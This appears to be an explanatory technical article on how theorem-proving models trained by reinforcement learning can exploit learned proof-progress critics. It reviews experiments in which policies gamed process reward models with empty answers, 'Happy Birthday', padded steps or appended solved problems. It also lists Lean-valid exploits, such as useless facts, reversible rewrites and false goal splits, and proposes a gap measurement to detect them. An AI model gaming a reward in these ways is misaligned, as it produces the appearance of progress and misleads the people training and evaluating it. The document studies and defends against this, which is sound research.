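# Keeping a Theorem Prover from Exploiting a Learned Proof-Progress Critic during Reinforcement Learning

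## What a proof-progress critic is and how a prover can exploit it

A proof-progress critic is a machine-learning model that scores how close an unfinished formal proof is to completion. A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language so strict that a computer can check every step. AI systems that write formal proofs, called provers, learn largely by trial and error. They attempt many theorems, a checker accepts or rejects each proof, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. The checker can only accept finished proofs, so a prover learns nothing from its attempts at a theorem it never proves. A critic could guide the prover by scoring those unfinished attempts. But the critic makes mistakes, and a prover rewarded for high scores may learn to exploit them by writing unfinished proofs that score well but lead nowhere.

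### Lean, tactics and the kernel

Much current research on provers uses Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. The user states a theorem and then proves it with tactics, commands that each change what remains to be proved. The proof state lists the open goals and the hypotheses available for each. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), a paper on an open-source prover of the same name, gives a small example. The goal is a − b = a, where a and b are natural numbers, with the hypothesis that b = 0. One tactic substitutes 0 for b, which leaves the goal a − 0 = a, and a simplifying tactic closes it. The proof is then complete because no goals remain.

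A tactic can also replace one goal with several. To show that nm = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0, the prover may split the problem into cases by whether each number is zero. The state then holds four goals, and the prover must prove all four.

Tactics are ordinary programs that may contain bugs, so Lean does not rely on them for correctness. Together they build a proof object, and the kernel, a small trusted part of Lean, checks the finished object against the original statement. An older version of Kripner and Straka's interface between their prover and Lean did not run the kernel on what individual tactics produced. As a result, it accepted 12 incorrect proofs that the prover found for problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition mathematics. Lean rejects the one proof that Kripner and Straka print. They now verify every proof directly in Lean.

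### When every attempt fails

In reinforcement learning, the prover, or policy, is usually a language model that assigns probabilities to possible tactics. Training samples several attempts at a theorem, gives each a reward, and adjusts the model so that the tactics in better-rewarded attempts become more probable. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) presents AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover that learned inside Lean in broadly this way. The simplest reward is 1 for a proof that passes the kernel and 0 for anything else. This reward is very hard to cheat because the prover can earn it only by proving the theorem.

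Its weakness shows in the arithmetic of a common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same theorem with one another. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, write the quantity that drives the update, the advantage of attempt i, as

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of that attempt and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tactics more probable and a negative one makes them less so. If every attempt fails, every reward is 0 and equals the mean, so the numerator is 0 throughout. Apart from a term that holds the prover near its starting point, nothing pushes the model in any direction, even if one attempt came within a single tactic of a proof.

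On hard theorems, all the attempts in a group usually fail. A prover that succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a theorem will fail all four in a group of the size Kim and Yun used about 96% of the time. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 24 attempts per theorem in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, and the same prover would still fail all 24 about 79% of the time. Their algorithm drops theorems on which all attempts fail or all succeed. They report that fewer theorems are usable as problems get harder, and they give this as a reason why their strongest starting model gained little.

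A shaping reward is meant to fill the gap. It is extra reward for intermediate steps, which the training program multiplies by a shaping weight λ and adds to the reward for a verified proof. Early versions used hand-written rules. Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021), in *TacticZero*, trained a prover for HOL4, another proof assistant, with a reward of 0.1 for a tactic that produced new subgoals, 0.2 for one that solved a subgoal, and −0.1 for any other outcome. A proof earned 5 or 15 depending on difficulty, and a failed attempt earned −5. They chose the −5 penalty to discourage the prover from piling up "irrelevant progress", so concern about exploitation predates learned critics. But each attempt had 50 steps, so a prover that produced new subgoals at every step would have earned 5 points before discounting, enough to cancel the penalty.

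Ji and colleagues tested a more recent rule, which rewarded each tactic for the share of open goals it removed, and found that it did no better than rewarding only success or failure. Their prover solved 67.2% of the MiniF2F test problems with the rule and 68.4% without it. The difference is about three problems out of 244, too small to show that the rule did harm. They also gave the bonus only on successful proofs, so it could not have helped with theorems on which every attempt fails. The number of open goals is also a crude measure of progress, since one hard goal can take more work than ten easy ones.

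### What the critic predicts

A proof-progress critic replaces the hand-written rule with a learned estimate. It takes a proof state, sometimes together with the tactics that led there, and usually estimates either the probability that the prover will complete the proof from that state or the number of steps still needed. Kim and Yun take the probability of completion as the ideal value of a partial proof, though they never estimate it.

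The probability of success and the number of remaining steps can rank proof states differently. A routine calculation may take fifteen tactics and almost never go wrong, while a one-line proof may depend on a lemma that the prover almost never finds. At a dead end, where no proof exists, the probability of success is 0, but the number of remaining steps is undefined.

George, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a step-counting critic in *LeanProgress*. They ran an existing prover on theorems from two Lean collections, kept the shortest proof it found for each, and labelled every state in that proof with the number of steps remaining. Most of the proofs were very short, averaging 2.47 steps, so they removed some of the short ones to raise the average to 10.1. They then fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict the label. Given the current state and the earlier tactics,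 the model predicted the exact number of remaining steps for 75.8% of 8,820 test states. Its mean error across all the test states was 3.15 steps, which implies that the wrong predictions were off by about 13 steps on average. The training data included only states from successful proofs, which is a more serious limitation if the score is used as a reward, because the data don't determine what the model predicts at a dead end.

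George and colleagues used the predictions to guide a best-first search, which keeps a list of unexplored states and always expands the highest-ranked one. The ranking normally depends on how probable the prover rated the tactics leading to each state. When they gave the predicted number of steps a weight of 0.2 in the ranking, the share of theorems proved in a test set from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, rose from 41.4% to 45.2%. When they ranked states by predicted steps alone, the share fell to 18.5%. The predictions evidently improve on the prover's probabilities when combined with them, but guide the search poorly on their own. George and colleagues suggest using the predictions as a reward for reinforcement learning, but leave that to future work. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026)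 describes a model that produces continuous scores for Lean 4, motivated by the needs of both search and reinforcement learning.

A flawed critic does far less damage when it guides a search than when it supplies a reward. If the critic only orders a search, a score that is too high wastes time, because the search expands a bad state before turning to another, but the prover still trains only on proofs that passed the kernel. NanoProof's critic, for example, predicts the depth of the remaining proof, and the search uses that prediction to choose where to look. When the score enters the reward, training changes the prover so that it reaches high-scoring states more often, whether or not proofs follow from them, which rewards the prover for exploiting the critic's mistakes. Experiments in natural-language mathematics have shown policies doing this, but direct evidence from Lean is scarce. Kim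 and Yun, for instance, left learned step scorers out of their comparison because they knew of no large set of labelled Lean steps to train one on.

### A failed attempt that earns more than a proof

Suppose a prover makes two attempts at the same theorem, and the critic scores each state by the estimated chance that the proof will be completed from there. The training program adds up the scores, with λ = 1, and adds 1 if the attempt ends in a verified proof. The numbers are invented.

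| Attempt | Critic's scores | Sum of scores | Proof reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.72, 0.80, 0.85 | 3.72 | 0 | 3.72 |
| Successful | 0.30, 0.20, 0.35, 0.90 | 1.75 | 1 | 2.75 |

The failed attempt earns more reward than the successful one. In a GRPO group containing only these two attempts, the failed attempt has an advantage of +1 and the successful one has −1, so the update makes the failed attempt's tactics more probable and the successful proof's tactics less probable. With the proof reward alone, the signs would be reversed.

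Two separate faults produce this result. One lies in the sum, which pays for every state visited and therefore favours long attempts. If the prover stays at the last state of the failed attempt and applies two more tactics that leave the score at 0.85, it collects another 1.70, which is more than the whole reward for a proof. Averaging the scores would remove that incentive, and here it would put the successful attempt ahead, at 1.44 against 0.62. (Other schemes pay for the change in score from one state to the next.)

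The second fault is the critic's own error, which changing the formula cannot fix. The critic gave 0.85 to a state from which the prover found no proof and 0.20 to a state on the way to one. A dip like that is plausible in real proofs, where a necessary case split can make the state look worse before it gets better. If neither attempt had succeeded, the proof reward would have been 0 for both, and the critic's scores alone would have decided which tactics the prover learned. The shaping reward exists for theorems where no attempt succeeds, so the critic has the most influence where there is no verified proof to check its scores against.

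### Valid tactics that achieve nothing

The kernel does not prevent this, because it blocks false proofs and the failed attempt above never produces a proof for it to check. Lean does check each tactic as it runs, but only for soundness. Kim and Yun write that a tactic that raises no error is a verified step "even if it does not contribute to closing the proof". The prover can therefore keep applying valid tactics without getting closer to a proof.

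The easiest way for a prover to exploit the critic is to add true facts that don't help the proof. Kim and Yun show a failed attempt at a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The prover put nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and stored the results as nine new hypotheses. It simplified them and then called omega, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic, which failed because it cannot handle a goal about an unknown function. Kim and Yun's training scheme relies on Lean's error reports and has no learned critic. It assigned the error penalty to the omega call and did not single out the nine useless facts, because Lean had accepted them all. A critic that had learned to associate a long list of hypotheses with a nearly finished proof might reward them.

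A prover can also rewrite an expression back and forth. Since a − b equals a + (−b), it can turn a difference into a sum and later turn the sum back into a difference. During its training, NanoProof found a 30-tactic proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) for complex x, though three of those tactics are enough. Much of the proof shuffles signs and the order of terms, and it uses this same rewrite in both directions. Unnecessary tactics were common. In a representative run, Kripner and Straka's pruning program shortened 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic. Those proofs were all correct, and the detours only made them longer. If the prover were rewarded for each high-scoring state, the detours would earn it some reward.

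A prover can also split a goal into parts that look easy, even if one of them is false. To prove 2 ≤ 5, it may pick any number m and prove 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5 instead. If it picks 100, the first part is trivial and the second is false. Lean still accepts the split because the two parts together would imply the original goal. Any decent critic should detect the false part with numbers this small, but it is much harder to detect with an unfamiliar algebraic bound. A critic that in effect averages over the goals will score the state too high, because the proof needs every one of them.

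Provers make moves like these even when they gain nothing by them. NanoProof discards a tactic if it leads to a goal that already occurred on the path from the original theorem, ignoring differences in naming, order and spacing. In a representative run, this cycle check rejected 18% of otherwise valid tactics. NanoProof's reward depends only on finished proofs and favours shallow ones, so the prover gained nothing by going in circles. The figure is therefore not evidence of exploitation, but it shows how often ordinary sampling produces valid tactics that make no progress, even without any reward for them. The check catches only exact returns to an earlier goal, so it misses tactics that add a useless fact, because the longer list of hypotheses makes the goal count as new.

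## Evidence that policies exploit learned step scores

The only evidence of how policies behave when a learned score rewards useless steps comes from natural-language mathematics, where researchers have trained policies on process reward models. A process reward model scores each step of a solution written in ordinary prose, much as a proof-progress critic would score the states of a Lean proof. In these experiments, researchers reward the policy's solutions using a fixed process reward model and also check the final answers. If the policy is exploiting the scorer, the score rises while accuracy stalls or falls.

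### Training on the score alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for US high-school students. The only reward was the score from a process reward model, and they ran the training with two such scorers. The Skywork scorer estimates the probability that a solution will succeed, and the reward was its score for the last step. The Qwen scorer is meant to find the first mistake, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step.

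With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a scorer that checks for mistakes has no basis for lowering its score.

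Before the training runs, the Qwen scorer had looked more robust than the small Skywork scorer. Tiwari and colleagues had searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when inserted. On solutions not used in the search, the string for the Skywork scorer raised its average score from 0.305 to 0.924, while the string for the Qwen scorer lowered its average from 0.287 to 0.245. But that attack could only add text to a flawed solution, whereas a policy in training can also leave the solution out.

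### How much of the gain was style

A rising score with flat accuracy could mean that the policy reasons better but still gets the answer wrong. Tiwari and colleagues tested this for the Skywork scorer by having a language model reword the trained policy's solutions to held-out AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. If the higher scores came from the mathematics, rewording should not lower them.

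The untrained policy averaged 0.246 on these problems and the trained policy 0.641. Rewording the trained policy's solutions brought the average down to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

and Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share to style. Rewording normally matters much less. On ordinary solutions, it lowered the scores of a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average. The comparison is inexact because the policy trained against the smaller model. The test also lacks a reworded version of the untrained policy's solutions, which would show how much of the drop comes from rewording as such.

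The remaining 57% of the gain persisted after the solutions were reworded, so it depends on their content. This is not evidence that the reasoning improved, because a scorer can overrate content as easily as style. For example, a long derivation with many intermediate results may score well and still be wrong.

The policy's weakness also limits what the experiment can show. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% amounts to about one of them and leaves almost no room to fall. The policy might not have improved under a perfect correctness reward either, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails. The runs show that a policy can push a learned score close to its maximum without solving more problems, but they can't show that the scorer held the policy back or that a stronger policy would have done the same.

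### Why the minimum delays exploitation

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used stronger policies and about 8,000 training problems. They trained their scorer on PRM800K, a public dataset of solutions with each step marked right or wrong by people. At first they used the standard reinforcement learning method of crediting each step with the sum of the scores from that step onward. With this method, training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training.

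Cheng and colleagues trace the collapse to how the scorer rated different kinds of steps. In one solution they analyse, it scored planning steps higher than the steps that carried out the work. Summing the scores magnified the difference, and the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

Their remedy, min-form credit assignment, replaces the sum with the minimum. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the credit for step t is

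G(t) = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

where r_t is the score of step t. The program approximates this by multiplying each score by a weight before summing:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

With a small T (0.1 in the paper), almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so padding no longer increases the reward, and the policy has to improve or remove its worst step.

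With min-form credit, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% that Cheng and colleagues got by rewarding correct answers. At training step 270, correct answers became much rarer while the score kept rising. By then the policy had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. This happened in all their runs that used the score alone. A solution with no real steps has no bad step to penalize, and because the scorer reads from left to right, it scores an opening line without information about whether anything follows. Min-form credit removed the reward for padding but did not correct the scorer's errors.

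The minimum would suit a proof-progress critic even less. In the invented example, both attempts at the theorem start from a state the critic scores at 0.30. The failed attempt never drops below that score, so its minimum is 0.30, while the successful attempt passes through a state scored at 0.20, which becomes its minimum. Without the reward for the finished proof, the failed attempt would still receive the higher reward. No attempt's minimum can exceed 0.30, because the starting state counts towards it, and a prover could get 0.30 by applying no tactics.

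### Equally good at ranking, unequal under training

*Stop Summation* leaves open whether every learned scorer fails this way. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) compared two scorers built from the same language model and PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels, and the other from the probabilities that the language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. Gadetsky and colleagues then trained three policies with min-form credit for up to 532 iterations, running each combination of policy and reward three times.

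| Policy | Scorer trained on human labels | Scorer trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapse around iteration 30 | Exploitation around iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse in under 50 iterations | None seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapse after several hundred iterations | None seen |

The policies trained on the human-label scorer ended up writing empty or nearly empty answers, which still scored about 0.65. Qwen2.5-7B exploited the other scorer more mildly, by writing one correct step and stopping. When asked for the sum of the values of n with |2n − 7| = 3, it split the equation into 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, stopped there, and scored 0.99.

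The difference between the scorers did not show up in a conventional test. When Gadetsky and colleagues used each scorer to choose the best of eight solutions, average accuracy was 60.0% with the human-label scorer and 60.1% with the other. The policy that wrote those solutions had not trained against either scorer, so the test included few of the degenerate answers that training later produced.

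The labels seem to have caused the empty answers. Gadetsky and colleagues trained another scorer by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels generated by the label-free scorer. When they used this new scorer to train Qwen2.5-7B, the empty answers disappeared, but the policy still exploited the scorer, this time by putting a whole solution into one long step.

Rewarding verified answers on a small share of problems can't be relied on to stop exploitation, since the two studies got different results. When Cheng and colleagues added a reward for correct answers on a tenth of their problems, training stayed stable and average accuracy rose to 53.3%. Gadetsky and colleagues did the same with their human-label scorer, and all three policies still learned to exploit it. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy did so sooner than it had without the verified answers.

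### A scorer that explains its verdicts

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained scorers that write out their reasoning before judging a step, which might make them harder to fool, and simpler scorers that give only verdicts. It then used these scorers to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the scorer's final verdict on the whole solution as the reward. Without rules on the format of an answer, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps and test accuracy fell to near zero. The policy attempted the problem, then appended a different problem that it had already solved. The scorer judged the appended problem and approved the answer.

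Rahman and colleagues stopped this with a format check that allowed a reward only if a solution had one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. With this check, training with the scorer that explains its verdicts brought the policy to an average of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on the correct answers. This is the best evidence here that a learned scorer can be a good reward, but the reward used only the overall verdict.

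Explicitly rewarding individual steps led to new exploits. When the share of steps judged correct made up 40% of the reward, the policy split its work into smaller and smaller steps. One problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. Another formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, and the policy packed entire solutions into one step. A scheme that used step verdicts more selectively reached 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the overall verdict alone, but it also led to extra steps unless the reward included a penalty for them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes more generally that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit.

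### Whether the same would happen in Lean

No published experiment appears to train a Lean prover on a learned critic's score. The nearest work is *IneqAgent* (2026), a system for proving inequalities in Lean, in which a language model compares each new version of a proof with the previous one and rates the progress from 0 to 1. The system uses this rating as a reward during proof search, not to train the prover. To guard against exploits, the model's instructions forbid credit for longer text, cosmetic edits, or deleting "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) without supplying a valid proof.

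Kim and Yun trained provers on rewards for individual tactics, but the rewards came from Lean's own checks. In one comparison, they used these rewards alone. Training levelled off without collapsing, and the prover solved 56.8% of the MiniF2F test problems in 64 attempts, against 56.7% before training. This result provides little evidence about exploitation. Every tactic in a verified proof received 1 and a valid tactic in a failed attempt received −0.05, so the prover had to finish a proof to get a positive reward. A learned critic that overrated a useless tactic could give it a positive reward even in a failed attempt.

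The argument for expecting exploitation in Lean is therefore by analogy. It assumes that the critic makes errors, that training steers the prover toward them, and that the prover can reach them with valid tactics.

The critic almost certainly makes errors. In *Expected Value Alignment*, Ji and colleagues tested Leibniz, their scorer for Lean 4, on pairs of proposed arguments for the same proof state, one correct and one flawed. It ranked the correct one higher in 84.6% of pairs. Lean should make errors rarer because it offers better training labels than natural language. A proof that passes the kernel shows that a state is provable, whereas a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. But a failed search doesn't show that a state is unprovable, and no algorithm can decide for every Lean goal whether a proof exists, so some errors will remain.

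Training is likely, but not certain, to find errors in the learned scores. The policy must first produce an overrated step by chance, and the GRPO update then makes that step more common. In the comparison by Gadetsky and colleagues, a full run produced about 272,000 solutions (532 iterations of 64 problems, with eight solutions per problem), and two of the policies completed such runs without exploiting the label-free scorer.

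Exploits are harder to find in Lean if the critic's only input is the proof state, because Lean prints the state in a standard form that leaves out most of the wording a policy could use to raise its score. The policy can still name hypotheses and add facts, and some critics also take earlier tactics as input. Rewarding verified proofs also discourages exploitation, but only on theorems where at least one attempt succeeds. On the rest, training resembles the runs on natural-language mathematics that used no correct answers.

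The remaining premise, that valid tactics can reach the critic's errors, is where Lean changes most. "Happy Birthday" is not a tactic, and Lean rejects it. A prover can't swap in an easier problem either, because Lean keeps the original goal open until the prover closes it. Other exploits have close equivalents that Lean accepts:

- Instead of appending a solved problem, the prover can prove an easy, unrelated fact inside the proof and leave the main goal untouched.
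- Instead of spreading a sum over 39 steps, it can break one rewrite into many small ones.
- Instead of stopping after a correct opening step, it can apply a routine first tactic, such as one that moves an assumption out of the goal, and stop there.

Many valid tactics make no progress toward a proof, but it is unclear whether a trained critic overrates the states they lead to, especially a critic like LeanProgress that learned only from successful proofs. Researchers could check this before training any prover by taking states from failed attempts, adding unrelated facts or applying reversible rewrites, and seeing whether the critic's score goes up.

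## The gap between predicted and realized proof success

Adding useless facts to old proof states can expose a critic's errors before training starts. Once a prover is learning from the scores, it may find errors that nobody thought to test for, so researchers need a measurement they can repeat as training goes on. The critic–outcome gap is the most direct one. It is the success the critic predicts on a sample of proof states, minus the success a prover then achieves from those states. For n states,

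gap = (1/n) Σ c(sᵢ) − (1/n) Σ yᵢ

where c(sᵢ) is the critic's predicted chance of completing the proof from state sᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 if a prover completes it and the kernel accepts the result, and 0 otherwise. A positive gap means that the critic is too optimistic on average.

Realized proof success depends on the prover and its search budget. A small prover may fail a hundred times on a state that a larger one proves easily, so a gap reported without the prover and the budget has no clear meaning. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) includes the same dependence on the model for natural-language mathematics, defining the success probability of a partial solution as the chance that a given language model, continuing from it, reaches the correct answer.

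### Measuring the gap

The measurement takes five steps:

1. Have the current prover attempt a fixed list of theorems, and collect every state it reaches, in failed attempts as well as successful ones.
2. Draw states at random from the collection and record the critic's score for each.
3. Run a fixed prover from each state, with the same search budget every time.
4. Check every finished proof with the kernel.
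5. Subtract the share of states proved from the mean score.

The states come from the current prover because its reward depends on those states. A critic can stay accurate on old states but be wrong about the ones the prover now visits. The list of theorems stays the same because a harder batch would lower realized success and could make an unchanged critic look worse.

Park and colleagues used much the same procedure. They had language models solve problems, cut the solutions off after each step, and had the models finish each fragment several times. The process reward models they tested tended to overestimate success, especially for weak language models and hard problems. They were not training the language models on these scores, so some positive gap is normal at the start of training, and the change in the gap during training matters more than its size.

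The search takes the most compute, but it is still practical for a team to run. In *Reap*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained Reaper-1, a Lean prover with 1.7 billion parameters. Running 32 searches on each of the 244 MiniF2F test problems took about three hours on 32 GPUs. At that rate, one search from each of 200 states would take about two and a half GPU-hours, while the prover's reinforcement learning took 1,440.

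With a fixed amount of computing, searching once from many states is better than searching many times from a few. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that the share of successful continuations is only an estimate of a state's chance of success. Eight searches from a state with a true chance of one half give an estimate with a standard error of 0.18, which is too rough to judge a single state, though such errors average out over a large sample.

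### Why the sample must be random

A sample of only the highest-scoring states can show a positive gap even if no training has taken place. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* why this happens for decisions in general. When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because choosing the highest estimate favours those that are high by luck. The EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry quotes their example of three options that are all worth zero. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three averages 0.85.

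The same thing happens with proof states. Suppose a prover has a 50% chance of success from each of 200 states, and the critic's scores scatter around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected gap over the whole sample is zero. But the 20 highest-scored states average about 0.67, a gap of 0.17 even though the prover isn't exploiting the critic.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which here would pull every score back to 0.50. The adjustment works for the states it was fitted to, but training changes which states the prover visits. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how misleading such a shift can be. The paper simulates assigning refugees to cities when no assignment can beat a random one. Standard evaluation with predictive models still reported employment gains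 of about 60%. Accurate, stable and well-calibrated models do not prevent the error, and neither does using separate models to choose the assignments and to evaluate them. A second critic is therefore a poor way to check the first. Unlike a refugee's placement, which can't be rerun, a critic's score can be tested by having the prover attempt the proof.

### An example with 200 states

Suppose a team measures the gap at the start of training and again later, each time on 200 random states. The numbers are invented.

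| | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted success | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| States proved | 116 (0.58) | 82 (0.41) |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Standard error | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The standard error comes from the usual formula for a proportion p, √(p(1 − p)/n). At the start this is √(0.58 × 0.42/200) ≈ 0.035, so a gap of 0.02 is indistinguishable from zero. The formula ignores variation in the critic's scores. A more careful calculation divides the standard deviation of the per-state differences between score and outcome by √200. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 and were uncorrelated with the outcomes, the standard error would be 0.039.

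The gap widened by 0.19, or 3.9 standard errors (the standard error of the change is √(0.035² + 0.035²) ≈ 0.049). Sampling noise alone would produce a change this large about once in 9,000 comparisons. Almost all of the widening comes from the fall in realized success. The critic's average score rose slightly, so a team that watched only the scores would have seen a small improvement.

This conclusion assumes that the 200 states are independent. States from the same theorem tend to succeed or fail together, because they share its difficulty. If the sample had ten states from each of 20 theorems, and outcomes within a theorem had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 2.3. The change would be 1.6 standard errors, which could well be noise. Sampling one state per theorem avoids the problem.

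### When the prover improves

A team might use its latest prover for the searches instead of a fixed one. As that prover gets better, it completes more proofs from the same states, and its progress can hide the critic's errors. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two effects for process reward models that score solutions to problems with images. If r is the score, q₁ the success rate of the policy that generated the scorer's training labels, and q₂ the success rate of the policy now in use, then

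r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The first bracket is the scorer's own error and the second is the difference between the policies. In their experiments the policy in use was weaker than the one behind the labels, so the second bracket was positive and the scores were too high. In prover training it is usually negative. Suppose that in the example above the starting prover did the searches, and that the current prover would have proved 0.60 of the later states. The gap measured with the current prover is

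0.62 − 0.60 = (0.62 − 0.41) + (0.41 − 0.60) = 0.21 − 0.19 = 0.02

and the critic looks as accurate as it did at the start. The agreement is a coincidence, and it need not last once the prover stops improving.

The remedy is to freeze a copy of the prover, preferably the one whose searches supplied the critic's labels, and use it as the reference at every check. However, the current prover may learn to set up lemmas that the frozen one can't use, which widens the gap even though the states are good. Running both provers on the same states helps. If both gaps are wide, the critic is wrong about both provers. If only the reference gap is wide, it's unclear whether the critic has become less accurate or the reference prover has become outdated.

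### When the search stops too early

With a small search budget, the prover can miss proofs it would find with more time, which lowers realized success and inflates the gap. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of budget on Reaper-1 by giving it 32 searches per theorem and varying the number of simulations, or passes through the search tree, in each. It proved 188 of the 244 MiniF2F test theorems with 512 simulations per search, 194 with 2,048, and 195 with 8,192. Increasing the budget sixteenfold raised the success rate by three percentage points, far less than the gap widened in the example.

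Budget matters more on theorems at the edge of a prover's ability. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) builds a Lean prover from general-purpose language models without further training. The prover samples five complete proofs of each theorem and runs a longer search only if all five fail. Allowing up to ten rounds of search instead of one added 8 proofs among the 69 remaining theorems with Claude Haiku 5.5 (12 percentage points) and 13 among 95 with GPT-6 Luna (14 points). States from failed attempts are probably more like these theorems than like the benchmark as a whole.

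A team can check for this by measuring the gap at several budgets, such as 500, 2,000 and 8,000 simulations. If the gap keeps shrinking as the budget grows, the prover was missing proofs at the small budget. If it levels off well above zero, more search with the same prover is unlikely to close it, although some unsolved states may still be provable by other means. The tested budgets should include the one used to produce the critic's training labels, since the critic's predictions refer to that budget.

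### When errors cancel

The mean gap can be zero for a critic that is wrong about every state. Suppose the reference prover succeeds on 90 of 100 easier states and 30 of 100 harder ones. Three invented critics all have a mean gap of zero:

| Critic | Score on easier states | Score on harder states | Mean gap | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
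| Uninformative | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Reversed | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Training on the reversed critic would push the prover toward the harder states. The expected calibration error detects this critic. This measure sorts the states into bands by score, takes the absolute difference between mean score and success rate in each band, and averages the differences, weighted by the number of states in each band. As Park and colleagues note, it can't detect a critic that gives every state the average success rate as its score. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome, distinguishes this uninformative critic from the accurate one. It rarely reaches zero even for a well-calibrated critic, so it is useful mainly for comparing critics on the same states.

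Acharya and colleagues compare predicted and realized proof success in Lean by score band. Their critic is a language model that reads a theorem and the failed attempts to prove it, then estimates the chance that further search will succeed.

| Critic's estimate | Proved, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Proved, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 2 of 23 | 1 of 29 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5 of 11 | 7 of 14 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 9 of 11 | 14 of 17 |
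| 0.6 or higher | 11 of 13 | 14 of 18 |

The critic separated hopeless theorems from promising ones but was too pessimistic about those in between. Even if every estimate lay at the top of its band, the mean predictions would be 0.43 and 0.45, below the realized success rates of 0.47 and 0.46, so the gap was negative for both models. Theorems rated below 0.1 got two rounds of search instead of ten, so the critic's estimate partly determined the outcome. This probably distorted the results only slightly, because rival methods that spent their full budgets on these theorems proved at most two of them. Nobody had trained this critic or used it as a reward, so the results don't show how accurate a critic would remain during training.

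Sorting by the critic's score brings back the optimizer's curse, since the top band will include cases the critic overrated by chance. The right comparison for each band is therefore the same band at the start of training.

### When the critic counts steps

A critic that predicts the number of remaining steps poses a different problem, because an unsolved state has no correct number to compare with the prediction. Reaper-1's critic predicts the remaining search effort, counted as one unit per tactic, and learns only from verified proofs. NanoProof's critic, built by Kripner and Straka, also learns from stored successful proofs. Suppose such a critic predicts six steps for each of 200 states, and the reference prover solves 82 of them in an average of six steps. The critic's average error on the solved states is zero, but that average excludes the 118 states the prover failed to solve.

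Converting predicted steps into probabilities lets the measurement include failed proof attempts again. Before training, the team groups states by predicted steps and records the share of each group that the reference prover completes. It keeps this table fixed, uses it to convert later predictions into probabilities, and computes the gap as usual.

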